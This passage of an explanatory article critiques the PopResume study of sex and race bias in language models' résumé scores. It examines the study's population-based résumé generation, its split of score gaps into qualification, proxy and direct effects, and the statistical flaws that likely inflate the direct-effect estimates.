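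The bundled features are harder to separate for race. Every version ended with a sentence about affiliations, such as a professional society for the applicant's ethnic group, and in some cases a language. Men and women of the same group had the same sentence, so it can't explain the gap between the sexes, but a difference between Black and white applicants could come from the society as easily as from the name. Some bundles also signalled race better than others. Four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but they recognised the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because the models answered that race could not be determined. Comparing Black and white applicants was therefore closer to comparing applicants of a known race with applicants of no stated race.

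Even the name, title and pronouns combine several features. "Mrs.", for instance, reveals that a woman is married, although this affected the salary estimates of only one of the five models. An auditor could keep separating features, but each additional one doubles the number of versions needed to test every combination, and many combinations would describe no real person.

### A population of résumés

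Another approach is to leave the features together and reproduce the way they occur in the population. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, created 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They built each one in four steps:

1. Draw a worker aged 18 to 44 from a large US Census Bureau survey, with the person's sex, race, age, state and level of education.
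2. Estimate the person's years of work experience from a second survey, which follows households over time.
3. Draw a first name that fits the person's sex and year of birth, and a surname that fits their race.
4. Write the résumé by fixed rules, with fictional schools and employers.

The men and women in this population differ in education and experience much as real workers do, but the résumés lack some real-world correlations involving the cues that most audits study. First names depend only on sex and age, so a Black woman is no more likely than a white woman of the same age to be called Lakisha. The fictional schools include no counterpart to a historically Black university such as Howard, and names are related to class only through sex, age and race.

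Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for the job. Yu and colleagues then split the gap in scores between men and women, or between white and non-white applicants, into a direct effect and two path-specific effects. The first path runs through education and experience, which they treat as qualifications, and the second through name and state, which they treat as proxies. They borrow the legal terms "business necessity" for the first path and "redlining" for the second.

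To define the two measures for sex, let S(q, p) be the average score men would receive if their qualifications followed the pattern of group q and their proxies the pattern of group p, where each group is m for men or f for women. S(f, m), for example, is the score of men with women's typical qualifications and men's typical names. Slightly simplified, the measures are

qualification effect = ½ [S(m, m) − S(f, m)] + ½ [S(m, f) − S(f, f)]

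proxy effect = ½ [S(m, m) − S(m, f)] + ½ [S(f, m) − S(f, f)]

Each formula averages the effect of changing one set of features when the other set follows men's pattern and when it follows women's. Without the averaging, the answer could depend on which set the auditor changed first. The direct effect is S(f, f) minus women's actual average score, which is the gap that remains when men have women's qualifications and proxies. The three effects add up to the total.

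Splitting the total effect can reveal opposing effects that cancel out in the averages, as in GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers. Men and women received almost the same average score, with a total effect of −0.03 points. But Yu and colleagues estimate that qualifications favoured men by 1.63 points, while proxies favoured women by 0.78 and a direct effect favoured women by another 0.88.

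The study describes five patterns across eight models, five jobs, two attributes and three formats (text, image, and image with a photograph). A single case can show more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Estimated effects | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination with the attribute unstated | Direct effect present | 49 of 80 |
| Masking | Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Qualifications only | Only the qualification effect present | 6 of 120 |
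| Proxies only | Only the proxy effect present | 6 of 120 |
| Mixed paths | Qualification and proxy effects both present | 53 of 120 |

### Direct effects with no direct route

The first pattern is the most striking but the least credible. In those 80 cases, the résumé had no photograph and did not state the applicant's sex or race. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the attribute from details such as names or education and then used it. But by their own definitions, an influence through names is a proxy effect, and an influence through education is a qualification effect.

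The rules for writing these résumés use the person's name, state, education, experience and age, and fill in the rest from lists for the occupation. Once those five features are fixed, a man's résumé and a woman's résumé differ only in random details unrelated to sex. Because the model can respond only to the text it receives, sex can affect the score only through those five features, so the true direct effect should be zero in all 80 cases. With 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would produce about four false alarms, far fewer than the 49 observed.

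Coarse categories are one likely source of the error. To make the estimates more stable, the researchers grouped the exact details that the models saw into broader categories. They sorted first names into typically male, typically female and neutral (along with a rough age group), merged 50 states into four regions, and reduced seven levels of education to three. A two-year associate's degree and a four-year bachelor's degree both count as "medium".

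Suppose a model gives 80 points to applicants with a bachelor's degree and 70 to those with an associate's degree, and ignores everything else. If 90% of the men and 80% of the women in the medium education category have the bachelor's degree, the men average 79 and the women 78. The analysis treats everyone in that category as equally educated, so it attributes the one-point gap to sex itself, although the gap comes entirely from the difference in degrees. This gap is larger than the direct effect reported for GPT-4o-mini.

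Poor overlap is another likely source. S(m, f) and S(f, f) both require the scores of men with women's names, but the data contain hardly any such men, so the statistical model has to extrapolate from those few or from people with neutral names. If it overestimates both quantities by 2 points, the direct effect will be 2 points too high and the proxy effect 2 points too low, while the errors in the qualification effect cancel.

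The published estimates show a similar pattern. In 19 of the 26 cases where the researchers found a direct effect of sex, the estimated proxy effect had the opposite sign. For Mistral-7B and construction labourers, the direct effect was −2.43 points and the proxy effect was +2.43. One of these two effects has no way to arise here, although a real model could in principle have opposing biases of the same size. The other 23 cases concern race. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so overlap should be less of a problem there, and the coarse categories are probably a bigger one.

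Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method on a model with a known bias, and they propose doing so. The résumés without photographs already provide such a test, since the correct answer for them is known to be zero, and the method does badly on it.

An auditor who can run the model has a simpler way to get the missing scores, which is to replace the names on the men's résumés with names drawn from women of the same age and score the résumés again. The data doesn't need to include men with women's names. This applies the minimal pair to a realistic population, and it would measure the effect of names without extrapolation.

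The results with photographs are more convincing, because a face can indicate sex and race to the model independently of the name and qualifications. When the researchers added computer-generated portraits, the direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. The clearest case was InternVL2-8B, a small model that reads images, which scored male and female construction labourers almost identically without photographs but favoured men by 7.2 points with them. That figure is the difference in average scores between men and women of similar age and race, so it doesn't depend on the doubtful split. The portraits may also have differed in hairstyle, glasses or other features, but these are part of what a photograph adds to an application.

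### Qualification or proxy

Even a perfect estimate of the two paths would not determine which features belong on each path. Yu and colleagues call their sorting of the features "one plausible operationalization" and say others are possible.

Each of the four features could be a fair or unfair basis for a hiring decision, depending on the job and the auditor's judgement. An employer may have a good reason to prefer a nurse who lives in the state, because American states license nurses. Years of experience matter in most jobs, but women lose more of them to caring for children, and an auditor may think that a model should not penalise that kind of gap. Education is essential for a teacher, but a preference for construction labourers with degrees looks more like Duke Power's unlawful diploma requirement.

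Labelling a feature as a qualification also doesn't show that the model gives it the right weight. Suppose each extra year of experience makes a developer slightly more productive, but a model adds five points for it, far more than the extra productivity justifies. Men with more experience will benefit from the excess, and the method will count their whole gain as part of the qualification effect, which it treats as permissible. To separate the justified part of the gain from the excess, the auditor would need data on how well people with different amounts of experience do the job.

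How an auditor sorts features into legitimate and illegitimate can change the verdict on the same scores. For software developers, GPT-4o-mini's qualification effect favours men by 1.63 points. An auditor who accepts both education and experience as legitimate will see no unfairness in that effect. One who objects to counting career breaks against women will classify experience as illegitimate and treat some of the 1.63 points as evidence of unfairness. The published figures combine education and experience, so that share can't be calculated from them. But the résumés and the code are public, so anyone who disagrees with the sorting can have a model score the résumés and repeat the analysis with a different sorting.
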